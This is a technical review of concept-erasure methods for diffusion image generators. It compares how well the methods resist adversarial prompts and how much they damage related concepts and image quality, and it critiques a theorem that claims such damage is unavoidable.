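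$$L_{\text{adv}} = \text{average of } -\log(1 - D(h)) \text{ over the concept prompt's vectors}$$

The loss is 2.30 when the discriminator assigns a 90% probability to a vector having come from a concept prompt, and 0.69 when it assigns 50%, which is no better than a guess.

On its own, this loss could also distort harmless prompts. A preservation loss therefore compares each anchor vector with the one that the original encoder produced for the same word:

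$$L_{\text{pres}} = \text{average of } 1 - \cos(h_{\text{new}}, h_{\text{original}}) \text{ over the anchor's vectors}$$

For nudity, the encoder minimises $0.5\,L_{\text{adv}} + 1.0\,L_{\text{pres}}$, and the denoiser stays frozen. Researchers also call this kind of training adversarial, but it trains the encoder against a classifier and uses no optimised attack prompts.

The discriminator examines every word, including words both prompts share, because the encoder mixes information between words. In "a nude woman in a forest", the vectors for "woman" and "forest" also contain some information about "nude", which the denoiser can use. Farashah and colleagues tested a version that aligned only the words naming the concept, and they also varied the weights of the two losses. The ASR here is the average over three fixed lists of adversarial prompts (MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell and P4D).

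| Version of TEA | Average ASR | FID (1,000 images) | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept words only | 11.76% | 42.89 | 30.88 |
| All words, preservation weight doubled | 4.96% | 42.63 | 30.97 |
| All words, standard weights | 1.14% | 46.50 | 30.65 |
| All words, preservation halved and $L_{\text{adv}}$ doubled | 0.41% | 52.65 | 30.01 |

Aligning all words, with more preservation, beat aligning only the concept words on all three measures, including image quality. TEA avoids the search for attacks, but among its versions that align all words, each gain in robustness still made the images worse.

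The exact wording of the anchors matters less. When the team made anchors by deleting the concept from each prompt, without adding any clothing, the average ASR was 2.50% and the CLIP score didn't change.

### A bound on the remaining risk

Farashah and colleagues justify the method with a bound borrowed from domain adaptation, the study of models that must work on data unlike their training data. Let $R_c$ be the concept risk on concept prompts, meaning the probability that the edited model draws the concept in response to one. Let $R_a$ be the same probability for harmless prompts. Then

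$$R_c \le R_a + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d, \qquad d = 2\,\sup_{\eta}\big|\Pr_a[\eta(z)=1] - \Pr_c[\eta(z)=1]\big|$$

Here $z$ is the encoded prompt, and $\eta$ ranges over a family of classifiers trained to recognise concept prompts from $z$. The divergence $d$ is zero if no classifier in the family does better than guessing.

Suppose the edited model draws nudity for 1% of harmless prompts, and the best classifier flags 54% of concept prompts and 46% of harmless ones. The divergence is twice the gap between those two flag rates, 2 × 0.08 = 0.16, so the model can draw nudity for at most 1% + 8% = 9% of concept prompts.

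The proof relies on the frozen denoiser receiving only $z$, which means each $z$ has a fixed probability $h^*(z)$ of leading to a picture of the concept. For any threshold $t$, the rule "$h^*(z)$ is above $t$" is a classifier, so the shares of concept and harmless prompts above the threshold differ by at most $d/2$. Averaging this difference over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives the difference between the two risks, which is therefore also at most $d/2$.

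The preservation loss should keep the first term small, because the original model rarely generates nudity for harmless prompts. Training against the discriminator is meant to shrink the second term.

The bound is correct, but it covers only prompts drawn from the same distributions as those in the formula. An attacker can choose a string of words that no language model would write when asked for a nude portrait, and the string's representation may lie far from both groups. The bound doesn't limit what the denoiser does with such a prompt. The bound is also an average, so a few prompts can still work every time even when $R_c$ is small.

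TEA's training also differs from its theory. The bound requires the family of classifiers to include rules based on $h^*$, which depends on everything the denoiser does with the whole prompt. TEA's discriminator is a two-layer network that takes one vector at a time as input, so an encoder could defeat it while the denoiser still responds differently to the two groups. TEA's low ASR is therefore an experimental finding that the bound makes plausible but doesn't guarantee.

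The bound does not protect quality either, because an encoder that gave every prompt the representation of a grey square would make both terms zero. Only the preservation loss prevents this, and it covers only the anchors, which for nudity are mostly descriptions of clothed women.

### DES, GLoCE and SalUn

Ahn and Jung (2025), in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, also changed only the text encoder. Their method, Distorting Embedding Space (DES), gives each unsafe prompt an explicit destination. For each one it finds the least similar safe prompt in a collection of 6,911 pairs, takes that prompt's vector $s$, and subtracts a multiple of the vector $n$ for "nudity":

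$$t = s - \lambda\,\frac{n}{\|n\|}$$

The encoder learns to send the unsafe prompt to $t$ while keeping safe prompts close to their original positions. It also learns to treat the word "nudity" like an empty prompt, so an attacker can't extract the concept's direction from the encoder. Ahn and Jung found that adversarial prompts moved away from "nudity" along with the ordinary unsafe prompts, which would explain why DES can resist attacks it wasn't trained on.

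GLoCE, short for Gated Low-rank adaptation for Concept Erasure, leaves the original weights alone and adds small modules to the denoiser. Lee, Lim and Chun (2025), in *Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, wanted to remove a person from a picture without spoiling the person next to them. Each module changes a layer's output $X$ to

$$(1-s)\,X + s\,(PX + b)$$

The gate $s$ is close to 1 where the output resembles the erased concept and close to 0 elsewhere. The matrix $P$ removes the main directions along which the concept varies and maps what is left to a related concept, such as "a celebrity". A few generated pictures are enough to calculate all these values without gradient training. With 50 celebrities erased, a face-recognition program still identified the other celebrity in 95.17% of shared pictures, compared with 74.83% when Lee and colleagues removed the gate.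 However, a user of an open-weight model can delete the modules.

*SalUn* (2023) uses gradients to find the denoiser weights that matter most to a concept, then retrains only those weights, pairing the concept with unrelated content.

### Five methods below 5%

Farashah and colleagues compared TEA with ten other methods for erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Five had an average ASR below 5% on the three lists, and of these, only AdvUnlearn trains against optimised attacks. Three of the less robust methods appear below for contrast.

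| Method | Average ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEA | 1.14% | 13.96 | 30.72 |
| DES | 1.18% | 14.08 | 30.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.38% | 14.37 | 29.17 |
| GLoCE | 3.10% | 13.98 | 30.16 |
| SalUn | 4.03% | 36.44 | 28.80 |
| ESD | 32.62% | 11.96 | 30.55 |
| UCE | 43.36% | 11.75 | 31.28 |
| SPM | 82.84% | 5.52 | 31.36 |
| Unedited model | 92.58% | – | 31.45 |

Training against optimised attacks is not necessary for a near-zero ASR on lists like these. Four methods achieved one without it, each in a different way, and three of them had an FID close to AdvUnlearn's or slightly better.

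The order of the top methods means little. The percentages are consistent with lists of 1,000, 107 and 272 prompts, and if those were the sizes, 18 prompts got past TEA and 19 got past DES.

Every method with a lower FID than TEA had an average ASR above 30%. TEA's FID was about two points higher than ESD's, but there are reasons to doubt that robustness always requires this loss. The FID here probably measures distance from the original model's pictures, so even harmless changes raise it. TEA also had a slightly better CLIP score than ESD while being far more robust. The lack of methods with an average ASR between 5% and 30% also reflects which methods the team chose to include, since the version of TEA that aligned only concept words scored 11.76%.

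The comparison covers one concept on one old model, and the developers of the winning method ran it. An earlier comparison by Ahn and Jung is probably not independent confirmation, because the attack success rates for AdvUnlearn, GLoCE and SalUn on the three shared lists match to two decimal places, although one paper names Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the other 1.5. ESD's rate on MMA-Diffusion, however, is 45.60% in one paper and 8.50% in the other, so some of the figures in the table may come from different detector settings.

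The image-quality results differ between the papers. Ahn and Jung measured an FID of 21.21 for GLoCE, about the same as SalUn's 21.14, whereas Farashah and colleagues found GLoCE far better than SalUn. Each team's own method had the lowest average ASR, and the best FID among methods with an average ASR below 5%.

### Attacks tailored to each model

All these lists contain fixed prompts. Ahn and Jung also ran white-box attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with nudity erased:

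| Method | UnlearnDiffAtk | CCE (learned vectors) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 95.78% | 35.13% |
| GLoCE | 64.08% | 21.82% |
| ESD | 60.56% | 18.12% |
| SalUn | 24.65% | 4.27% |
| AdvUnlearn | 19.72% | 6.15% |
| DES | 18.31% | 5.76% |

None of the methods brings UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate near zero. GLoCE did worst of the five erasure methods, although it averaged only 2.93% on Ahn and Jung's fixed lists. Lee and colleagues reported a lower but still high 39.44% for the same attack. The CCE results overstate the methods' robustness, because this version of the attack succeeded only about a third of the time even against the unedited model.

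DES matched AdvUnlearn under an attack that neither had been trained against in exactly that form, even though DES training doesn't search for adversarial inputs. Their results differed by 1.41 percentage points, or about two images if the test used the standard 142 prompts. Farashah and colleagues found TEA more robust than both under three white-box attacks, including UnlearnDiffAtk, but did not test it against learned vectors.

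Methods that search for adversarial inputs have the lowest published rates for nudity under UnlearnDiffAtk, such as 8.45% for AEGIS and 1.42% for EraseFlow combined with AdvUnlearn. Those figures come from other papers with other set-ups, but they suggest that training against attacks can add protection beyond what DES offers.

### Damage that FID and CLIP scores miss

DES seems to cause almost no loss of quality by the usual measures. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that it even improved FID, from 17.23 to 16.23. The team then used TIFA, a benchmark that scores each picture using questions about the objects, colours, numbers and relationships in the prompt. If the prompt asks for three dogs and the picture shows two, the TIFA score falls, but FID and CLIP score would hardly change.

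The unedited model scored 76.3 on TIFA, DES scored 71.6 and AdvUnlearn scored 63.1. DES lost 4.7 points, which is much less than AdvUnlearn's 13.2 but still a considerable drop, and its accuracy on prompts about food fell by 13.0%.

Yousaf and colleagues trace the loss to the text encoder. After erasure, the vectors for ordinary prompts lie closer together, keeping 80% of their original spread under DES and 72% under AdvUnlearn. Their nearest neighbours also change, so "three golden retrievers" may end up closer to an unrelated prompt than to "two golden retrievers". This evidence is correlational, but the team also tested a remedy, SAGE, which adds two terms to DES. One penalises any loss of spread, and the other preserves the similarities between neighbouring prompts. SAGE reduced the average ASR from 67.6% in the unedited model to 1.2% and scored 75.4 on TIFA, which suggests that most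 of the damage done by DES was avoidable.

Yousaf and colleagues did not test TEA. Farashah and colleagues argue that TEA doesn't compress the whole space, because a simple classifier can still separate nudity prompts from unrelated captions almost perfectly. But this result gives little evidence of whether ordinary captions remain as distinct from each other as before, which TIFA depends on.

### A newer generator and longer lists

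TEA did less well on Stable Diffusion 3.5, a transformer-based model with three text encoders. Farashah and colleagues trained all three, each against its own discriminator, and compared the result with DES and SAFREE, a method that steers generation without training:

| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Average ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 42.79% | – | 32.25 |
| SAFREE | 25.10% | 9.80 | 31.88 |
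| DES | 24.86% | 8.87 | 32.12 |
| TEA | 7.49% | 11.03 | 31.13 |

TEA was easily the most robust of the three but also had the worst image quality. Its CLIP score was 1.12 below the unedited model's, compared with 0.73 below on version 1.4, and its remaining ASR was also higher than on that version. DES was level with TEA on the older model, but here it stopped fewer than half of the attacks that had worked before. A near-zero ASR on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is evidently a poor predictor of robustness on newer models. TEA's encoders can also be used in another generator, FLUX, without further training, though with weaker results.

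Erasing more concepts also does more damage. The team used TEA to erase one, five and ten celebrities from version 1.4 and checked whether a face-recognition program could still identify 100 others. Its accuracy on those 100 was 89.8% for the unedited model, 89.7% with one celebrity erased and 82.6% with ten. The program recognised the erased celebrities less than 1% of the time.

With five or ten celebrities erased, GLoCE kept the others close to the original level but left 5.2% of the erased ones recognisable. It was also much easier to attack than TEA. With ten identities erased, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 19 of 50 attempts against GLoCE and two against TEA. These tests erased at most ten identities, too few to show how either method would work for a provider that wanted to block hundreds of public figures.

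### SuMa and push-pull anchoring

Individual people and characters are hard to erase cleanly because they have so many closely related concepts. *SuMa* (Subspace Mapping) begins with an experiment on why such concepts come back. Its developers erased a concept, searched for a new vector that restored it, erased that vector too, and repeated the process. Erasing two of these vectors together left an average ASR of 85.32% under CCE, but erasing three reduced it to 3.21%. They concluded that a concept occupies a subspace spanned by several independent directions, and that an erasure method has to cover all of them.

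SuMa uses essentially the same search as CCE to find the vectors that span this subspace, then edits the cross-attention layers to project them onto a nearby subspace. The nearby subspace comes from an early stage of each search, when the vector still stands for something more general, such as "cat" instead of "Grumpy Cat". SuMa is only a partial exception to training against attacks, because it still runs these searches, though it does so beforehand and not at every update.

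| Erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CCE: AdvUnlearn | CCE: STEREO | CCE: SuMa | FID: AdvUnlearn | FID: STEREO | FID: SuMa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and breeds | 76% | 5% | 12% | 18.47 | 27.33 | 18.33 |
| Van Gogh's style | 83% | 0% | 5% | 17.73 | 28.04 | 17.18 |
| Celebrities | 77% | 2% | 9% | 17.53 | 26.33 | 17.94 |
| Characters such as R2D2 | 95% | 3% | 17% | 18.37 | 27.04 | 22.34 |

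The unedited model's FID was 17.04, so SuMa resisted learned vectors with little loss of quality, except when erasing characters. STEREO probably looks worse here than it should. SuMa's developers re-implemented it and found that erasing Van Gogh raised FID by 11 points, whereas two other teams found a rise of 2 to 4.

The choice of replacement affects both image quality and robustness. For objects and breeds, taking the second subspace from step 70 of the search instead of step 50 improved FID from 18.33 to 17.32 but raised the attack success rate from 12% to 56%. A closer replacement changes the model less and leaves more of the concept in place.

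*Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* controls this distance directly. Let $W_0$ and $W$ be the original and edited cross-attention weights, $p_e$ the vector for the erased concept and $p_g$ the vector for a general one, such as "person" for Barack Obama. The method adds two penalties:

$$\max\big(\text{sim}(Wp_e, W_0p_e) - m_{\text{push}},\ 0\big), \qquad \max\Big(m_{\text{pull}} - \frac{\text{sim}(Wp_e, W_0p_g)}{\text{sim}(W_0p_e, W_0p_g)},\ 0\Big)$$

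The first penalty pushes the concept away from its old meaning, but only until the similarity drops to $m_{\text{push}}$. The second makes the concept keep at least a share $m_{\text{pull}}$ of its original similarity to the general concept. If "Barack Obama" starts with a similarity of 0.6 to "person" and $m_{\text{pull}}$ is 0.4, the edited version must keep a similarity of at least 0.24. Because both penalties stop at a limit, the edit goes no further than needed.

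This preserved ordinary pictures very well. After nudity erasure, their CMMD distance from the original model's pictures was 1.43, compared with 13.94 for ESD and 139.47 for STEREO. But UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 8% against STEREO. Its success rate was also 83% against SuMa, which was not designed to erase nudity. The developers of push-pull anchoring suggest adding STEREO's search for adversarial inputs as a first stage, which would bring optimised attacks back into the training.

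## Why erasing one concept can damage others

The developers of push-pull anchoring found that STEREO damages other concepts, and *ActErase* (2026) reports the same for objects. The benchmark study *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) concluded that erasure techniques in general fall short in preserving quality. Wang and colleagues argue that better engineering can't fully fix this, because a model represents concepts such as horses and donkeys in overlapping ways, so any edit that reliably removes horses must also disturb donkeys. Their comparison of thirteen methods shows a widespread tendency toward such damage, but their mathematical proof that it is unavoidable has gaps, some of which leave room for more precise edits.

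### Overlapping regions

Wang and colleagues give Stable Diffusion 1.4 a prompt $p$, stop halfway through denoising, and read the output of the cross-attention layer in the middle of the U-Net. They average this output over all positions in the picture to get one vector, $\Phi(p)$. The activation region $R_c$ of a concept $c$ is the set of these vectors for all prompts whose pictures show $c$. The vector for a prompt about a jockey at a racetrack is therefore in the horse region if the picture contains a horse.

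They then thicken each region by adding every point within a distance $\rho$ of it, which gives $R_c^{\rho}$. For an erased concept $u$, the overlap coefficient is the share of its thickened region that other concepts also occupy:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{vol}\big(R_u^{\rho} \cap \bigcup_{c \ne u} R_c^{\rho}\big)}{\text{vol}\big(R_u^{\rho}\big)}$$

If $\kappa$ is 0, the concept shares no space with any other, and if it is 1, other concepts occupy all of its space.

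Calculating volumes in a space with so many dimensions is impractical, so the team estimated $\kappa$ by counting. They ran 50 prompts per concept and, for each concept, found the share of horse activations that had one of that concept's activations within the median distance between two horse activations. The estimates were 0.89 for dogs, 0.82 for bears, 0.81 for horses, 0.77 for cats and 0.27 for castles.

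Much of the figure for horses comes from animals that are themselves horses, such as mares. Mares alone cover 78% of the horse activations, while donkeys cover 41% and zebras 30%. The estimates also depend on the denoising step and the layer measured. The value for castles was 0.77 at an earlier step and ranged from 0.00 to 0.39 across six layers. The ranking of the concepts was more stable than the values.

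### The lower bound

An edit is $\varepsilon$-robust if every prompt has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of producing a picture that shows the erased concept. (This $\varepsilon$ is a probability, not the noise $\epsilon$ in earlier formulas.) The edit achieves $\gamma$-preservation if it moves the activations of prompts for other concepts by less than $\gamma$ on average, with every concept counting equally.

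The theorem rests on two stated assumptions. The smoothness assumption is that a small change in activations can cause only a small change in the output. Let $g(\theta, p)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ draws the erased concept for prompt $p$. Then for the original weights $\theta^*$ and the edited weights $\theta$, there is a constant $L$ such that

$$|g(\theta^*, p) - g(\theta, p)| \le L\,\|\Phi_{\theta^*}(p) - \Phi_{\theta}(p)\|$$

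The same inequality must hold between two different prompts. The displacement assumption is that a robust edit moves every activation in the erased concept's region by at least some distance $\Delta > 0$.

The proof then has three steps:

1. A horse prompt that always produced a horse must now produce one with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The probability has fallen by at least $1-\varepsilon$, so by smoothness the activation has moved by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$.
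2. Other concepts share a fraction $\kappa$ of the horse region. Wang and colleagues infer that at least a fraction $\kappa$ of the prompts for other concepts fall in the shared part, and that the edit moves these by the same minimum distance.
3. Averaging over all prompts for other concepts gives the result:

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

If $\kappa$ is above zero, the right-hand side is positive even for small overlaps, so perfect erasure and perfect preservation cannot go together.

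For horses, $\kappa$ is 0.81. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $L = 0.0034$, the edit must move other concepts' activations by at least 0.81 × 0.95 / 0.0034 ≈ 226. Erasing horses with STEREO moved the activations for neighbouring concepts by 233.4 on average.

For each concept, Wang and colleagues calculated the $L$ that would make the bound equal the displacement they had measured, so this close match doesn't test the theorem. A more meaningful result is that STEREO's values of $L$ were nearly the same for all five concepts, between 0.0032 and 0.0035. But the researchers took $\kappa$ from the middle layer and the displacement from a later one, whereas the theorem needs both from the same layer. The appendix gives $\kappa$ for the later layer: 0.39 for castles, 0.36 for cats, 0.61 for horses, 0.91 for bears and 0.76 for dogs. With these values, $L$ varies much more across concepts, from 0.0015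 to 0.0050.

AdvUnlearn's results are also hard to reconcile with a single $L$. After it erased cats, the model drew no cats in 100 pictures from prompts that hinted at one, which implies an $\varepsilon$ of about zero on the paper's own measure. With $\kappa = 0.77$ and $L = 0.0034$, neighbours should have moved by at least 226, but they moved by 110.5. $L$ may differ between edited models, but then it doesn't set a common limit for all methods.

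The team also estimated $L$ separately, by changing prompts slightly and comparing the results. No pair of prompts gave a value above 0.174. This estimate used averaged activations from the middle layer, so its units differ from those above. The bound for horses becomes 0.81 × 0.95 / 0.174 ≈ 4.4, and in the same units STEREO moved neighbours by about 9.0. This is consistent with the theorem, but the theorem would also allow an edit that moves neighbours about half as far. The estimate tests smoothness only within the original model, while the proof compares the original model with the edited one.

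### From shared volume to shared prompts

The inference about prompts in the second step needs an extra assumption, which Wang and colleagues call mass-volume regularity and state only in the appendix. They assume that at least a fraction $\kappa$ of prompts for other concepts land in the overlap, which they say holds if activations are spread roughly evenly over each region.

An even spread wouldn't be enough, because the coefficient $\kappa$ is a share of the horse region, while the proof requires a share of the prompts for everything else. An overlap that covers most of the horse region may contain almost none of those other prompts.

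In the paper's own list of 65 concepts, horses have seven neighbours among the other 64, and according to the paper, distant concepts contribute almost nothing to the overlap. Even if every prompt for those seven landed in the horse region, they would make up 7/64, or 11%, of the prompts instead of 81%. The lower bound would then fall from 226 to about 31. A longer list would reduce it further, since most things a generator can draw have little in common with horses.

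The argument is more plausible if it is limited to neighbouring concepts, such as horse and donkey. Testing it would then require knowing what share of donkey prompts land in the horse region, but the experiments instead measured what share of horse activations have a donkey activation nearby.

### Telling a donkey from a horse

The proof also requires the edit to move a donkey's activation as far as it moves a nearby horse's. The displacement assumption covers only activations inside the horse region, so Wang and colleagues extend it to the thickened region "by continuity", meaning that nearby points should move in similar ways.

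Continuity doesn't guarantee that erasing one concept damages others, even under the paper's smoothness assumption. Suppose one prompt always produces a horse and another always produces a donkey. The probability of a horse differs by 1 between them, so their activations must be at least $1/L$ apart. With $L = 0.0034$, that is about 294, which is more than the 279 that the edit has to move the horse's activation. An edit could therefore move the horse's activation to the donkey's and leave the donkey's where it was. Between the two points, the displacement would shrink gradually from at least 294 to zero, so the edit would be continuous. The edited model would draw a donkey when asked for a horse, but would still draw donkeys correctly.

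A picture of a mare is a picture of a horse, so an edit that stops the model from drawing horses for any prompt must also stop it from drawing mares. This follows from the definition of robust erasure, whether or not the two concepts have overlapping activations.

An edit can also use information that $\Phi$ leaves out. The vector comes from one layer at one step and averages over the whole picture, so two prompts may have similar vectors but differ elsewhere in the network. The original model must use some such difference if it draws a donkey for one prompt and a horse for the other. Some adapters are designed to use these differences too. The adapter in *GRACE* (2026), for example, acts more strongly the more the current activations point in directions associated with the erased concept. The theorem doesn't settle how well this can work against an attacker, so that has to be tested experimentally.

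### Displacement and visible damage

Even a correct lower bound on displacement would not be a lower bound on damage. Smoothness means that a small displacement can't do much harm, but it doesn't follow that a large one must. The activations might move in a direction that changes the background and leaves the animal intact. The paper's figures contain clear examples:

| Erased concept and method | Average displacement of neighbours | Neighbours kept |
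|---|---|---|
| Dog, ESD | 235.4 | 93.5% |
| Dog, STEREO | 257.0 | 1.8% |
| Castle, ESD | 128.4 | 83.0% |
| Castle, STEREO | 75.9 | 32.0% |

When erasing dogs, STEREO moved neighbouring concepts only 9% further than ESD did, but it destroyed nearly all of them, while ESD destroyed few. When erasing castles, STEREO moved the neighbours less than ESD did and damaged them far more. The direction of the change evidently matters more than its size. Even allowing for ESD's weaker edits, which removed dogs from only 75% of pictures, the distance a concept moves is a poor measure of damage.

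### Thirteen methods on five concepts

The experiments are more persuasive than the proof. Wang and colleagues erased dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, with each of thirteen methods. Besides the prompts for neighbours and controls, they used direct prompts, which named the erased concept, and indirect prompts, which left out the name but included words that often appear with it in captions, such as "jockey" and "saddle" for horses.

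The table gives averages over the five concepts. "Removed" is the share of pictures from direct prompts in which the classifier did not find the erased concept. The last two columns show neighbour preservation and control preservation relative to the original model.

| Method | Removed | Neighbours kept | Controls kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6% | 88.6% | 99.3% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 85.1% | 98.7% |
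| ESD | 80.7% | 80.6% | 97.0% |
| TRUST | 94.2% | 76.4% | 98.0% |
| EraseDiff | 79.4% | 73.4% | 95.8% |
| CPE | 99.6% | 71.9% | 99.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 71.5% | 99.4% |
| SAFREE | 91.4% | 64.7% | 85.7% |
| SAeUron (four concepts) | 78.4% | 59.0% | 89.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 99.6% | 58.8% | 89.1% |
| SalUn | 93.7% | 58.4% | 90.2% |
| RECE | 99.4% | 56.1% | 93.5% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 18.0% | 70.8% |

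To erase a concept, SEOT adjusts the encoded prompt during generation, TRUST retrains only the parts of the network most associated with that concept, and SAeUron switches off internal features that correspond to it.

None of the thirteen methods both removed more than 90% of the erased concept and kept more than 80% of its neighbouring concepts. Twelve of them kept at least 85% of the controls, so the damage was concentrated near the target. This is good evidence that existing methods tend to lose related concepts when they erase thoroughly.

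It is weaker evidence that methods that erase well must damage neighbours. The two thresholds are arbitrary, and TRUST missed the second by less than four points. The methods that erase well also vary a lot. AdvUnlearn and STEREO removed nearly the same share of direct requests, but AdvUnlearn kept four times as many neighbours. Their erasure rates may be even closer than the table suggests, since STEREO's results for the individual concepts average 98.5%, not the 99.8% that the paper reports. STEREO resisted indirect prompts better. These produced the erased concept in 3.5% of its pictures, compared with 9.0% for AdvUnlearn and 58.7% for the unedited model. Closing this 5.5-point gap seems unlikely to require losing half of all neighbours, especially as Safe Latent Diffusion had a rate of 0.5% and kept 58.8% of them.

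STEREO's results for castles and cats are more worrying than its 1.8% for dogs, because the dogs' neighbours are all dogs themselves. STEREO kept 32.0% of castles' neighbours, such as palaces and cathedrals, and 27.6% of cats' neighbours, which apart from kittens are wild species such as tigers and lynxes.

The experiment used no prompts from optimised attacks. The theorem's $\varepsilon$ covers every possible prompt, but the experiment averages over a list of indirect ones, so it probably overstates the methods' robustness. ESD, for instance, removed the concept in 80.7% of direct requests here but resisted few attacks in other tests. A comparison that tested both optimised attacks and neighbour preservation might show a steeper trade-off.

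The theorem predicts more damage for concepts with more overlap. STEREO's results follow this order exactly, from 32.0% of neighbours kept for castles down to 1.8% for dogs. ESD's results depart from it, with the largest share kept for dogs (93.5%), the concept with the most overlap, and the smallest for bears (58.0%).

Wang and colleagues added five concepts to fill in the range and tested four methods on them. The average share of neighbours kept fell steadily as $\kappa$ rose, from 65.0% for snakes ($\kappa = 0.37$) to 58.8% for cars ($\kappa = 0.83$). This drop was in the predicted direction, but six points is small when the overlap more than doubles. The choice of method mattered much more. For cars, STEREO kept 16.0% of neighbours and EraseDiff kept 78.7%, though EraseDiff also failed to remove about half the cars.

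A few combinations passed both thresholds. SEOT removed castles from 98.0% of pictures and kept 98.2% of the neighbours. AdvUnlearn removed castles from 100% and kept 83.1%, and ESD removed snakes from 97.9% and kept 81.3%. Castles and snakes have the lowest overlap of the ten concepts, and Wang and colleagues suggest measuring $\kappa$ in advance to find out which concepts a developer can erase cleanly. The suggestion is promising, but two concepts are far too few to establish it.

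### SDXL and FLUX

The team repeated part of the experiment with ESD on two newer generators, SDXL, which has a U-Net with cross-attention, and FLUX, a transformer that processes text and image together:

| Erased concept | SD 1.4: removed | SD 1.4: neighbours kept | SDXL: removed | SDXL: neighbours kept | FLUX: removed | FLUX: neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 66% | 87.4% | 99% | 90.9% | 83% | 37.8% |
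| Castle | 88% | 83.0% | 91% | 85.0% | 85% | 40.5% |
| Dog | 75% | 93.5% | 77% | 77.1% | 78% | 35.6% |

On SDXL, neighbour preservation fell as overlap rose from 0.65 for cats to 0.72 for castles and 0.92 for dogs. Wang and colleagues present this as support for the theorem. But the results for cats and castles pass the thresholds that no method passed on average on the older Stable Diffusion 1.4. ESD erased cats far more thoroughly from SDXL than from the older model and also preserved slightly more of their neighbours. An overlap of 0.65 evidently did not prevent a good result on direct prompts, the only kind for which the paper gives SDXL's erasure rate.

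On FLUX, erasing a concept also removed more than half of its neighbours, while at least 95% of controls survived. The theorem remains untested on FLUX because the model has no separate cross-attention layer to measure, and the substitute the team tried gave an overlap of 0.99 even for concepts as different as airplanes and teapots. Architecture may not be the only reason results differed between generators, because the team also trained different sets of weights and used different settings for each, such as 500 training steps on FLUX and 200 on the other two.

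Wang and colleagues targeted only animals, plants and everyday objects. They did not test nudity, violence, artistic styles or real people, which are the concepts developers most want to remove. Nudity might well be harder to erase than horses, because it overlaps with ordinary pictures of people, but the results for horses can't show how much harder.

### Protecting the concepts most at risk

Adversarial preservation, an earlier attempt to reduce the damage through better targeting, was not among the thirteen methods. In *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024) first measured which concepts erasure damages. Erasing "nudity" mainly affected "women", "men" and "person", and erasing "garbage truck" mainly affected "boat", "car" and "bus". Neutral prompts such as "a photo", which many methods use to keep the model stable,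 were much less sensitive, so preserving them does little to protect the concepts most at risk.

Adversarial preservation looks for the endangered concepts during training. With $c$ for the erased concept, $\varnothing$ for a neutral prompt and $a$ for a concept to preserve, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_a\ \|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \epsilon^*(x_t, \varnothing)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, a) - \epsilon^*(x_t, a)\|^2$$

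The first term replaces the erased concept with something neutral. The second is a retain term whose target changes. Before each update, the program searches a vocabulary for the concept $a$ whose predictions the edit has changed most, and the update then pulls that concept back towards its original behaviour. This search finds harmless concepts that the erasure is damaging, whereas AdvUnlearn's inner search finds inputs that restore the erased concept.

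*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) extends the same group's work by examining what should replace an erased concept. The team erased single concepts from a set of 25 in five families, such as dogs and vehicles, and measured the effect on the others. Most of the damage stayed within the erased concept's family, which supports the idea that overlap matters. But two unrelated concepts, "oboe" and "bell cote" (a small housing for church bells), were damaged whichever concept was erased. The original model drew these two correctly only about 60% of the time, so weakly learned concepts seem to be fragile regardless of overlap.

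Replacing the target with a synonym preserved other concepts but failed to erase the target. Replacing it with an unrelated concept damaged other concepts about as much as using an empty prompt. The best replacement was a closely related concept that wasn't a synonym, such as another spaniel for the English springer. This is much like moving the horse's activation to the donkey's, the kind of edit that the proof doesn't rule out.

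Their resulting method, Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), searches for such a relative automatically. Both papers tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 by erasing five of ten object classes at once and checking the other five:

| Method | Erased classes removed | Other classes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 22.0% | 78.0% |
| UCE | 100% | 23.4% |
| ESD | 95.5% | 41.2% |
| Adversarial preservation | 98.6% | 55.2% |
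| AGE | 98.1% | 73.6% |

AGE erased more than ESD did and still came close to the original model's accuracy on the remaining classes, so most of the damage from the older methods was avoidable. However, the ten classes, which include churches, golf balls and parachutes, are mostly unrelated to each other. The result therefore shows that better targeting protects distant concepts, but not how well AGE protects closely related ones.

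Both methods also removed nudity better than ESD. At a detector threshold of 0.5, ESD produced exposed body parts for 2.36% of the I2P prompts, compared with 1.70% for adversarial preservation and 1.53% for AGE. FID also improved, from 17.14 with ESD to 15.52 with adversarial preservation and 14.20 with AGE. At a more sensitive threshold of 0.3, AGE's rate was 5.06%, barely below ESD's 5.32%, while adversarial preservation's was 3.64%. The I2P prompts are ordinary requests, so these results don't show whether either method would resist an optimised attack.

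### Removing only what sets a concept apart

In *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026) blame much of the damage on edits that don't separate a concept's identity from the visual structure it shares with other concepts. Suppose a model represents horses as (1, 1) and donkeys as (1, 0), where the first number stands for a four-legged body and the second for whatever is specific to horses. Removing the whole horse direction changes the donkey to (0.5, −0.5), which halves its body value. If the edit instead sets only the second number to zero, the horse becomes (1, 0) and the donkey is unchanged. Their method, CARE, uses a small set of concepts to be preserved to work out which part of the target's direction is safe to remove. They report that it preserves other concepts better than earlier methods of the same type, with competitive erasure.

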